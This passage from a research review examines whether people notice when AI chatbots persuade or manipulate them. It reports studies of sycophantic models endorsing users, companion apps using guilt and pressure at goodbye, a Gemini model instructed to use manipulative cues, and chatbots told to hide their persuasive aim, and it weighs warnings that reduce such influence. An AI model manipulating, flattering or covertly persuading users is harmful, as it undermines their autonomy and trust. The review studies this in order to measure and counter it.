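| Finance, goal and cues | 65% | 3.47 | 3.82 |
| Health, goal only | 41% | 2.48 | 2.73 |
| Health, goal and cues | 55% | 2.64 | 2.99 |

In the policy and finance tasks, the average participant leaned towards agreeing that a one-sided AI advocate was balanced and had the user's interests at heart. But participants in the policy task did notice some difference, rating Gemini 0.20 points less balanced when it had instructions to use manipulative cues. With nearly 1,200 people in each group, a gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

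In the health task, by contrast, instructions to manipulate made Gemini more effective and led people to rate it as more balanced and more concerned with helping them. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training made Gemini stick closely to its script on health, which participants found repetitive and unhelpful. The instructions to manipulate may have made it less rigid. If so, people probably judged Gemini's honesty by how pleasant the conversation was.

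### Chatbots that agree

A sycophantic chatbot can mislead people without having an agenda of its own, simply by telling them they are right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models said the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of these cases.

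In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model for eight rounds. Those who talked with the sycophantic model ended up more convinced that they had been in the right than the other group, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its responses higher in quality and trusted it more. Because everyone talked with an AI, it is unclear how much of the gap came from flattery raising people's confidence and how much from the other model lowering it. The published version of the study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, describes three experiments with 2,405 people and reaches the same conclusions.

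Politics seems to be similar. Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* quotes the researchers on people's "preference for and blindness to sycophantic AI". Their paper had not yet gone through peer review at the time.

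A person can reason well and still be misled by an AI that agrees with her. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows this mathematically and tests it with a puzzle in which people try to discover the rule behind a series of numbers. Suppose the rule is "even numbers", but a user thinks "multiples of four" is equally likely. She suggests "multiples of four" to the chatbot, and it gives her five examples, all multiples of four. If she assumes that it drew them at random from numbers that fit the true rule, each example is twice as likely under her suggestion as under "even numbers", because only half of all even numbers are multiples of four. Five examples multiply the odds in favour of her suggestion by 2⁵ = 32, so she should be about 97 per cent sure of it. But if the chatbot picked the examples to match her suggestion, she would have seen multiples of four whichever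 rule was true, and she should still be only 50 per cent sure.

She is mistaken about how the chatbot chose the examples, though each example is correct and so is her arithmetic. Klenk's account emphasises this kind of fact about the speaker. In the experiment, 29.5 per cent of people who received random examples discovered the rule, compared with 5.9 per cent of those who used an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot behaved much like one explicitly instructed to confirm the user's guess.

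*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who realised that it would endorse any position, and who then no longer knew which of its responses to believe. Some lost confidence in work it had praised. These accounts come from people who noticed, so they do not show how common noticing is. But they fit Cheng and colleagues' point that flattery is hard to recognise in a single answer to a personal question, because there is no correct answer to compare it with. A pattern across several answers is easier to see. The woman with the chatbot could open a new conversation, say that she opposes the charge and see whether it still agrees with her.

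### Tactics that people notice

The clearest cases of people noticing manipulation come from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, said goodbye 200 times to chatbots on each of six apps. On five of the apps, the chatbots used guilt, pressure, curiosity or similar tactics to try to keep the user talking in 37.4 per cent of their replies. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used these tactics.

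The researchers then had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion based on GPT-4 and say goodbye. The companion answered with either an ordinary farewell or one of five replies taken from the apps. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a brief goodbye followed by one of the same five replies or a more neutral farewell, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

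| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) and says "you're not going" | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Says it exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 0.93 | 70.0 |

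People who read the exchange rated all five of the apps' replies as more manipulative than the ordinary farewell, so they could recognise even the mild tactics when asked. But only some of the tactics put them off the app. Grabbing the user and begging put them off most, while promising one more thing did not put them off at all, even though it kept people talking by far the longest.

Tone seems to have made the difference. De Freitas and colleagues argue that the coercive and needy replies stood out because they were impolite and unpleasant, while a friendly tone disguised the others. The timing probably helped too. The user had just said she was leaving, so a reply that tried to stop her conflicted with something she knew she wanted. Someone asking about a congestion charge has no such plan for the chatbot to interfere with. The raters also had an easier task than a user would, because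 they were judging a single reply in someone else's conversation.

Noticing a tactic did not always stop it from working. About a third of the people who replied to the grab objected, with remarks such as "Are you threatening me?". The analysis suggests that anger led people to send more messages, though not to stay longer. Others kept replying out of politeness. Across the five tactics, three-quarters of those who wrote back repeated that they were leaving, but their replies were already some of the engagement the tactics were meant to produce. For this reason, *AI Watchdog* (2026), which presents software that flags manipulative tactics, tested separately whether users recognised a tactic and whether they went along with it.

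An AI can also influence people through its actions, without arguing, and this may be harder to notice. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) compared ways an assistant can resist a user's decision. When the assistant openly questioned the decision, participants saw that it was trying to change their minds, with average ratings between 3.90 and 4.60. The average was only 2.37 when it used "artifact substitution", supplying something other than what the user asked for, compared with 2.57 when it simply did as it was told.

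## Why can introspection miss a change of belief?

People can observe what they think, but they often have to guess why they think it. Someone who uses introspection, or looks into her own mind, to judge how a conversation affected her may overlook a cause that seems implausible, or may have forgotten the arguments that moved her. She may also notice no biased thoughts and conclude that nothing swayed her, or remember being persuaded as having learned something. Still, recent experiments have found introspection more accurate than many psychologists expected.

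### Guessing at causes

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people explain their judgements by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such a judgement, not by observing the mental process behind it. In one experiment, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Those who had memorised "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such questions, the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

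About half of the students who gave the expected answer would have given it anyway. To allow for this, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number who reported an influence, when asked directly about the pairs, by the estimated number who had been influenced. The result ranged from 0 to 244 per cent, so students missed the influence entirely for some words and greatly overstated it for others. But if half the students had memorised each pair, only about four would have been influenced on each question, and a ratio with such a small denominator will vary widely by chance.

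An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows tested the theory more directly. Women read a job application and judged the applicant. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during her interview. The readers then said how each detail had influenced their judgements. Observers who had never seen the application guessed how such details would influence a judgement. The correlations were:

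| Judgement | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she was | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| How intelligent she was | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The readers gave much the same answers as observers who had not judged anyone. The readers were right about intelligence, but so were the observers, because everyone knows that good grades make a person seem intelligent. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct explanation is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

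The low correlations in the last column are weak evidence because each is based on only five details. With five points, a correlation of −0.31 has an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.94 to 0.79. Averaging over readers also removes anything that individuals knew about their own reactions. In 1978 the psychologists Smith and Miller objected to the statistical tests, reanalysed this experiment and found evidence that the readers had some access to their mental processes. They also complained that no evidence could refute Nisbett and Wilson's theory as stated.

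*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) adds that participants may have been responding to what they thought the researchers expected. In another of the experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nearly all of them denied that position had mattered, but Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people might deny this to avoid looking foolish.

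If the theory is even partly right, a user's account of how a chatbot affected her will depend on her ideas about chatbots, much as Ross thought recalled attitudes depend on people's ideas about change. Nisbett and Wilson also list causes that people tend to overlook, and several occur in conversations with AI. One is the order in which information appears. Another is something that did not happen, such as a chatbot not mentioning that a congestion charge would cost shift workers money. People also expect large effects to have large causes, so a ten-minute chat may seem too trivial to have shifted an opinion held for years.

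Researchers could test this by giving outsiders a short description of a conversation and asking them to estimate how much it changed the user's belief. If users' own estimates were no more accurate than the outsiders', there would be little reason to think users had observed the influence.

### Opinions that outlast their reasons

In *Cognitive Learning, Cognitive Response to Persuasion, and Attitude Change*, Greenwald (1968) found that people's opinions did not depend on which arguments they remembered. So someone who remembers few of a chatbot's arguments could be wrong to conclude that it had little effect on her.

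In his experiment, some participants studied six arguments for American foreign aid and others studied six against it. The two groups ended up with different opinions, which still differed a week later. Yet by then, those who had read the arguments against aid remembered only 2.4 of them on average, down from 3.6. Three more groups read all 12 arguments. One tried to memorise the arguments in favour, another the arguments against, and the third all of them. Participants who concentrated on one side remembered an average of 3.0 arguments from that side and 0.3 from the other, but the three groups' opinions did not differ detectably, either immediately or after a week.

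Each of these groups had only 18 or 19 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. But groups of about the same size did differ when they had read only one side. People probably weighed all 12 arguments as they read, then remembered their conclusion after forgetting most of the reasons. The same could happen after a conversation full of facts. A month later, the woman might still favour the congestion charge but be unable to name the claims that persuaded her. If one of those claims turned out to be false, she might not realise that her opinion had depended on it.

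A study of people with amnesia appears to go further. In *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001) tested 12 patients who could not form lasting new memories because of brain damage, and 12 people of similar age without amnesia. Each person ranked 15 art prints, chose which of two pairs to hang at home, and later ranked the prints again. Each pair combined a print the person liked with one they did not. People often come to like what they chose more and what they rejected less. Psychologists usually explain this as a way of reducing cognitive dissonance.

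The gap between the chosen and rejected prints widened by 2.33 places among the patients and 1.98 among the others. The patients could not remember their choice. Of the prints they correctly recognised from the choice, they classified only 44 per cent correctly as chosen or rejected, when guessing would give 50 per cent. The others classified 91 per cent correctly. Lieberman and colleagues conclude that a person's attitudes can change to fit her behaviour even if she does not remember it. They note that the change might have happened at the moment of choice, while the patients still had the choice in mind.

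However, tastes may not have changed. A first ranking is an imperfect measure of what someone likes, and her choice provides more information. If she likes a print more than her first ranking suggests, she is more likely both to choose the pair that includes it and to rank it higher the second time. The gap would then widen even if her tastes had stayed the same, an objection that Chen and Risen raised against this kind of experiment in 2010. The researchers also tracked prints that nobody had chosen between, and the rankings of those prints barely moved. This doesn't answer the objection, because no choice had sorted those prints into favourites and rejects. And if tastes never changed, people with and without amnesia should show the same widening, as they did. Greenwald's experiment is therefore better evidence that opinions can outlast the reasons for them, and it also involved arguments,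 unlike this one.

A University of Waterloo thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), studied people's memory of conversations with an AI. Participants discussed free trade or a legal market in kidneys with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. The chatbot appealed to consequences, moral duties or emotions, or told a story. Most attitude changes lasted at least a week. After seven weeks only the stories still had an effect, although the overall change across all strategies remained after 18 weeks.

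People who remembered the conversation vividly tended to have changed their attitudes more, but accurate memory of the argument did not predict change. This fits Greenwald's results. The correlation with vividness doesn't show that vividness causes persuasion, because people who have changed their minds may think back to the conversation more often and so remember it more vividly. If the finding holds for newer models, a user who can repeat little of the argument from an old conversation may still have been influenced by it.

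### Other people, but not me

People may accept that an influence is real but deny that it affected them. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which people received increasingly strong electric shocks. Some had first taken a dummy pill that the researchers said would cause trembling and a racing heart. These people tolerated four times as much current as the others, presumably because they blamed the pill for symptoms caused by the shocks. When a researcher interviewed 12 of them, only three said they had blamed the pill. After hearing the theory explained, they typically found it interesting and thought many people would react that way, but said they had not.

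The psychologist Emily Pronin and her colleagues call the source of such answers the introspection illusion. A person who wants to know whether she is biased searches her thoughts for signs of bias. Bias rarely appears as a thought, so she finds nothing and concludes that she is objective. She judges other people by what they do and by her general beliefs about human nature, both of which suggest that they are biased. In 2007 Pronin and Kugler reported an experiment in which observers had access to another person's thoughts as well as her behaviour. People still saw themselves as less biased than others, so having more information about themselves did not fully explain the difference. They gave more weight to their own introspection than to someone else's.

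If this applies to persuasion, it would help explain the third-person effect, the belief that the media influence other people more than oneself, which the sociologist W. Phillips Davison described in 1983. The trolley experiment gives a hint of the same pattern with ChatGPT. Participants were more likely to say that they would have made the same judgement without its advice than to say that others would have.

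To find out who is mistaken, researchers would need numerical estimates and a control group. Suppose a chatbot moves opinions by 11 points on average. Participants say, on average, that it moved them by 3 points and would move the average participant by 9. If everyone were correct, both answers would average 11, because the participants are the people being averaged. So they underestimate the effect on everyone, but especially on themselves. If they had answered 11 and 20, they would still have shown a third-person effect, but their average estimate for themselves would have been right. The gap between the two answers alone therefore doesn't show that people are unaware of being influenced.

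People sometimes deny that an influence affects anyone, not just themselves. Latané and Darley found in experiments that people are less likely to help a stranger in distress when there are other witnesses. Participants denied that the other witnesses had affected them, and people who read about the experiments predicted that witnesses would affect neither themselves nor anyone else. People may deny that an influence affects anyone when it seems implausible, but admit that it affects others, though not themselves, when they have heard about it. If so, publicity about persuasive chatbots could make users worry about other people's opinions without making them less confident in their own.

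### Persuasion that feels like learning

Goethals and Reckman questioned the students whose views on bussing had shifted during a group discussion, and none said the discussion had changed their position. Most said it had broadened their awareness of the issues or supported what they already thought, according to the passage Nisbett and Wilson quote. In the petition experiments, too, the AI conversations that participants found most informative tended to change attitudes most.

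A person who says she learned something from a chatbot may be right. If it accurately told her how much traffic a congestion charge had prevented in another city, she learned a fact and had a good reason to change her mind. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the chatbot therefore didn't persuade her.

Influence is also harder to recognise when people supply the arguments themselves. Greenwald and Albert asked about 180 students to think of five arguments for a randomly assigned side, either career-focused or general university education. Each student then spent about as long studying another student's arguments for the opposite side. Every set of arguments was written by one student and studied by another, so the students' own arguments and the ones they studied were equally good on average. After 20 minutes on an unrelated task, the students leaned towards the side they had argued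 for. They also remembered far more of their own arguments and rated them as more original.

Greenwald does not claim to know why the students' own arguments had more effect. They may have been easier to remember, more trusted because of their source, or better suited to the person who thought of them. But the experiment fits his broader theory that a message persuades people through the thoughts they have in response to it. By this theory, a chatbot might persuade the woman more by asking how she would feel about her children cycling to school than by telling her that the charge would make the roads safer. She would then produce the argument herself and later remember it, correctly, as her own, so she would not find it if she searched her memory for what the chatbot had told her.

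AI writing suggestions are a less clear case, because the arguments come from a model but end up in the user's essay. Accepting a suggested phrase also takes much less thought than inventing five arguments. Researchers could test whether writers come to treat the suggestions as their own by showing them their essays a week later and asking which ideas had been theirs. If the ideas they wrongly claimed were also the ones that had changed their views most, that would help explain why the assistant that praised standardised tests was more persuasive than a list of its arguments.

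### Where introspection does better

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, offer a more limited explanation of the failures Nisbett and Wilson describe. In their model, people can report information they are paying attention to, because it is in short-term memory. If people are asked about something they never paid attention to, they have to infer the answer, and the errors come from these inferences. The wording and timing of the question therefore matter. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a problem can report her steps as she takes them, but someone who is asked after a long series of problems how she generally solved them has to piece together an answer.

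Detail also makes a person's account more believable. Ericsson and Simon point out that someone who says only that she broke a problem into smaller goals could be guessing, but someone who can describe specific goals that fit the rest of the evidence probably remembers them. Similarly, a user who says that a figure about bus journeys made her reconsider is more believable than one who says that the chatbot was persuasive, particularly if the transcript shows that her tone changed after she read the figure. She could still be wrong about how much the figure influenced her.

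The best recent evidence for introspection comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, each described by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices and correlated them with each person's report. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments on homes, and 0.57 in one on films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding these people still left correlations of 0.75 and 0.82.

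These experiments also include the comparison with outsiders that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. Observers saw all of another person's choices and earned more money if they guessed the weights accurately. The people who had made the choices were not paid for accuracy, yet their reports were more accurate, with an average correlation 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. The result also surprised specialists, since the 147 decision researchers whom Morris, Carlson and colleagues asked to predict the correlation for homes guessed 0.44 on average.

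The researchers recognise that the conditions were favourable to introspection, because the features were laid out in a table and participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing. The results also don't rule out that people relied on private knowledge, such as memories of earlier choices, rather than observing their minds. More importantly for felt change, knowing how one weighs things now is different from knowing that the weights have changed.

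Suppose that the woman's support for the congestion charge depends only on safety, on which she scores it 70 out of 100, and cost, on which she scores it 20. Before the conversation, safety has a weight of 0.4 and cost a weight of 0.6. Afterwards, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3:

- before: 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 20 = 40
- after: 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 20 = 55

She could accurately report that she now cares mostly about safety and still believe that she always has. She would then pass the test with the homes but miss the whole 15-point change. Morris, Carlson and colleagues propose an experiment that would come closer to testing whether people notice such a change. Researchers would alter how people choose, in a way that is hard to predict, and then ask them what changed. The alteration could be a conversation with a chatbot, if researchers estimated each person's weights before and after it.

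People also seem to have some awareness of influences as well as weights. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) tested 727 people on 11 well-known biases, such as letting a number they had just seen affect an estimate. People's reports of how much each bias had influenced them correlated with its actual influence at 0.3 to 0.45. If both are normally distributed, someone who was influenced more than average would report above-average influence 60 to 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Measurement error probably makes this modest advantage look smaller than it is.

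The theories and experiments suggest that introspection should work best when people noticed the influence, would expect that kind of influence to matter, and are asked about it soon afterwards. Straight after talking with the chatbot, the woman could probably say which of its arguments she found most important. She would be less reliable about what it had left out or what she would think if they had never spoken, and both would be harder to judge after a month.

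She should not rely on feeling sure of her answer. *People confabulate with high confidence* argues that people can invent explanations for a decision they had little basis for, and be confident in those explanations. In the experiments with homes and films, accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves insightful about their own minds were no more accurate than others.

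## Does a warning, or spotting the bias, reduce the influence?

Some warnings can reduce an AI's influence, in some experiments by about half. Telling people that they are talking with an AI makes little difference, but telling them beforehand that it has been set up to persuade them, or that it leans against their party, usually leaves them less persuaded. Researchers do not yet know whether people who spot the bias themselves are influenced less than people who miss it.

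The woman discussing the congestion charge might know that she is talking with an AI, that the AI is biased or meant to persuade her, or that her view is changing. She could know any one of these without the others, and researchers have mostly studied the first two.

### Knowing that it is an AI

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking with an AI. In the week before the rule took effect, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether this knowledge weakens persuasion. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot introduced as outreach from a campaign for one of 60 policies. The policies came from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, and so did the chatbot's instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that aim. One group saw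 no notice, a second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation, and a third saw the same label and also read the chatbot's instructions.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the group without a label and by 13.1 points in the group with only the label. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

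The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking with an AI. In every group, 98 or 99 per cent said afterwards that they had talked with one, and 29.5 per cent of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when people mistake an AI for a person and then learn the truth. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite work by Boissin and colleagues, who found that a conversation was about equally persuasive whether people believed their partner was an AI or a human. In the trolley experiment, too, advice had about the same effect whether people thought it came from ChatGPT or from a moral advisor.

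### Spotting the bias without help

A user may notice that a chatbot is biased without being warned. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats, who talked with a version of the 2022 model GPT-3.5. The researchers instructed it to lean left, lean right or stay neutral, and did not tell participants which. Each person did two tasks, in random order. In one, they discussed two obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. In the other, they played a mayor dividing a budget between public safety, education, veterans and welfare.

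The biased chatbots influenced participants in both tasks, even when the bias opposed their own party. After talking with the right-leaning chatbot, for example, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5.

Afterwards, 54 per cent of the people who had used a biased chatbot said it was likely or definitely biased. Fisher and colleagues found no significant effect of recognising the bias in either task, and suggest that people who recognised it were influenced about as much as those who did not. They add that the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

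A more basic problem with the analysis is that its statistical model used a single term for spotting the bias of either chatbot, so it could have shown no effect even if spotting the bias gave strong protection. The opinion task counts a move to the left as negative and a move to the right as positive. Suppose the left-leaning chatbot moves people who miss its bias by −1 point and people who spot it by −0.5, while the right-leaning chatbot moves them by +1 and +0.5. Spotting the bias would then halve the influence. But people who spotted it would score 0.5 points higher than the others with the left-leaning chatbot and 0.5 points lower with the right-leaning one, and these differences would cancel. A better model would estimate the effect of spotting the bias separately for each chatbot.

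The 54 per cent is also hard to interpret on its own. If half the people who used the neutral chatbot had also called it biased, most of those who correctly called theirs biased could have been guessing. The question also came after the tasks, so the answers may partly reflect the chatbot's influence, because someone it had persuaded would have less reason to think it was biased.

Fisher and colleagues also report that people who said they knew more than most about AI were somewhat less influenced, but the evidence is thin. Only one of 12 tests reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 12 independent tests would produce at least one such result 46 per cent of the time even if knowledge made no difference. In that one test, Democrats who claimed more knowledge of AI moved further left than other Democrats after discussing conservative topics. This result is an average across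 all three chatbots, so it does not show that they resisted the bias of whichever chatbot they used. The researchers describe the finding as a hypothesis for further work.

### Telling people about the bias or the aim

Experiments that assign warnings at random avoid these difficulties. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who read the chatbot's instructions learned which policy it would argue for, how it would try to persuade them and that it was supposed to hide this. Their support for the policy rose by 6.3 points, half as much as in the group without a notice. After adjustment for other factors, the difference between the groups was 6.8 points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2).

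These people also rated the conversation as more manipulative than those who saw only the label did, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, and said they had mentally argued against it more. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which had no information about what each person had read. People who saw only the label therefore faced the same hidden attempt to persuade them, but found it less manipulative because nobody had told them about it. This fits the earlier experiments in which people gave misleading AI systems good ratings.

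The disclosure combined the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to hide the aim, so the experiment does not show which of these mattered. The experiment also required people to exchange at least two messages with the chatbot. In real life, some people would presumably close the window after reading such a notice, which would reduce the influence further.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, instead told some participants that the AI leaned towards the party they opposed. All 2,144 participants were American and held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control increases the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to change one of these beliefs in three exchanges. Before the conversation, one group read that ChatGPT's training data favoured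 the opposing party's views. A second group read this and facts linking Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to that party, and saw a photograph of him with one of its leading politicians. A third read that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, but not in which direction, and a fourth read nothing.

Belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who read no notice. It fell by 0.93 points (23 per cent less) among those who read about the training data, and by 0.86 points (28 per cent less) among those who also read about Altman. The notice that did not state a direction had no detectable effect, and the margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about 17 per cent in the fall.

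People who had read the stronger message wrote more during the conversation and argued more with ChatGPT. ChatGPT persuaded them less, and they also rated it as less persuasive, by about a third of a standard deviation. Average ratings of persuasiveness tracked actual influence here, unlike in the conversations about feminism. But people who have just read that an AI is biased may give it a low rating for that reason alone.

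A more general warning also reduces the AI's influence, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), which had not been peer reviewed as of September 2026. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Some first read a short paragraph explaining that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. In the second experiment, another group also learned which side the AI would take.

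Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48.1 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5). The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI.

That percentage is less certain than its interval suggests. When the researchers pooled the same results in points, the warnings reduced the change by 2.06 points, only about a quarter of the 8.42-point average change among unwarned people. The two calculations weight the experiments differently, so they need not agree, but the gap is large. One possible reason is that the percentage divides the warning's effect on each topic by the change among unwarned people who discussed that topic, and the second experiment had only about 27 of them per topic. If they happened to change their views a lot, the warning would seem to have prevented more change, and that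 topic's result would also look more precise and get more weight, which would push the pooled percentage up.

Another feature of the design lowers this estimate. The AI argued against people's initial answers unless those answers were near the middle of the scale. Some of their later movement towards the middle was probably noise, as with the students who had given extreme answers about spanking. A warning cannot prevent noise, so it may have removed a larger share of the real persuasion than of the measured change.

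### Conspiracy theories and an openly persuasive AI

An announced intention to persuade does not always make people much harder to persuade. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to find out why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Their first experiment had 1,290 American participants, each of whom described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 and then talked with GPT-4, which argued against it. The researchers changed one feature of the procedure at a time:

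| Version | Fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 points |
| People knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| People met the AI as an opponent in a debate | 11.9 points |
| People rated their belief earlier | 10.3 points |

None of these differences was statistically clear. Each changed version had 131 to 137 people, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, more than half the standard effect. For people who knew the AI's aim, the results are compatible with anything from a 56 per cent reduction in the effect to a 23 per cent increase. Costello and colleagues calculate that the conversation probably kept at least half its effect, but a loss of a quarter would easily fit their results. The experiment therefore conflicts less with the evidence that warnings can work than it first appears to.

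Still, people had reasons to listen to this AI even if they knew it was trying to persuade them. When the researchers told it to persuade people without using evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Someone who knows that a lawyer is paid to defend a client may still be convinced by a train ticket showing that the client was in another city.

The version with the earlier rating addresses a different worry, that measuring a belief may alter it. In the standard procedure, people explained their evidence for the theory before giving their first rating, and explaining it might already have changed their confidence. People who gave the rating first started at 82.5 on average, compared with 80.5 in the standard version, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and their belief fell by almost the same amount. So moving the first rating did not noticeably affect the measured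 change. But everyone still gave a rating before the conversation, so to find out whether the rating itself matters, researchers would have to compare these people's final answers with those of a group who gave no initial rating.

### Training people in advance

*LLMimic* is a tutorial that tries to teach people how AI models come to be persuasive. It takes about 15 minutes, whereas a warning takes seconds to read. The user plays a language model in training. She predicts the next word in a sentence, imitates sample answers and chooses the replies that people would prefer. Some of the examples involve stereotypes, manipulation or emotional appeals. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested the tutorial in *Train Yourself as an LLM* by assigning 274 Americans to either it or a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked with an AI that asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked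 for money without giving a cause, or recommended hotels and promoted some of them as "featured".

The tutorial reduced the odds that people would comply with the AI by 42 per cent (odds ratio 0.58, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96). Odds are the number who comply divided by the number who refuse, so the number who complied fell by less than 42 per cent. When the AI asked for money without giving a cause, 32.4 per cent of the people who had watched the video agreed to pay. If the tutorial had its average effect there, that figure would fall to about 22 per cent, so about two-thirds as many people would still comply. The confidence interval only just excludes no effect, and people knew they would not lose any real money.

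It is unclear how the tutorial works. People who took it rated their own knowledge of AI more highly, but these ratings did not predict who gave in to the AI. This is another reason to be cautious about the link that the experiment with politically biased chatbots found between self-reported knowledge and resistance. People who took the tutorial also rated the hotel agent as more persuasive than people who did not take it (5.23 against 4.44 out of 7), though they were somewhat less likely to choose the hotel it promoted.

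All of these interventions may also have changed what people were willing to report. A person who has just read that a chatbot is trying to manipulate her may not want to admit that it succeeded, so she might move her rating back towards its starting point. Orchinik and Rand's first experiment is partly protected from this problem because its measure of opinion included a choice between two charities that could receive a donation, though this was only one of five items. A follow-up after a month would help, because people would then have less reason to defend the answer they gave on the day.

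### Knowing that one's own view is moving

None of these experiments told people during a conversation that their opinion was changing. A researcher could do this by asking the woman for a new rating after each of the chatbot's messages and showing her that her rating had gone from 40 to 46 to 51. She might then consider whether she had heard a good reason for each change.

Two experiments described earlier hint at the effect of reminding people of their initial view. Wu and colleagues kept people's first answers on the screen while they gave their second, so people could see exactly how far they were moving, and they still moved towards the AI's position. But everyone could see their first answer, so we can't tell whether they would have moved further without it. In Laird's small experiment, students did not change their attitude if researchers reminded them of the old one before they had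 settled on a new one. Software that flags an AI's tactics as they appear gives people a different kind of information, which is relevant to whether they can defend themselves by watching their own minds.

### Why did the warnings about writing assistants fail?

The successful warnings are hard to reconcile with the results of Williams-Ceci and colleagues, who told people that a writing assistant was biased and found that it shifted their opinions as much as those of people who weren't warned. Their experiment may have missed a small benefit, but probably not one as large as the best results in studies of conversations. On the assumptions used earlier, it would have about an 83 per cent chance of detecting a warning that halved a half-point shift.

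The timing of the warnings does not explain much about why some worked and others didn't. The successful warnings all came before the conversation, but Williams-Ceci and colleagues also warned some people before they started writing, and that warning failed too. Timing could still explain why telling people afterwards did not help, because they could no longer argue with the suggestions as they read them.

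The content of the warnings looks more promising. Setting out how much of the change remained after each one gives:

| What people learned | Experiment | Share of the change that remained |
|---|---|---|
| They were talking with an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 104% |
| AI systems may have biases, with no direction given | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 98% |
| The AI would try to change their minds | Costello and colleagues | 84% |
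| The AI's training data favoured the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 77% |
| The same, with the company's head linked to that party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 72% |
| Someone can instruct an AI to persuade and to present one side | Orchinik and Rand | 52% |
| The AI's aim, its method and its instruction to hide the aim | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 50% |

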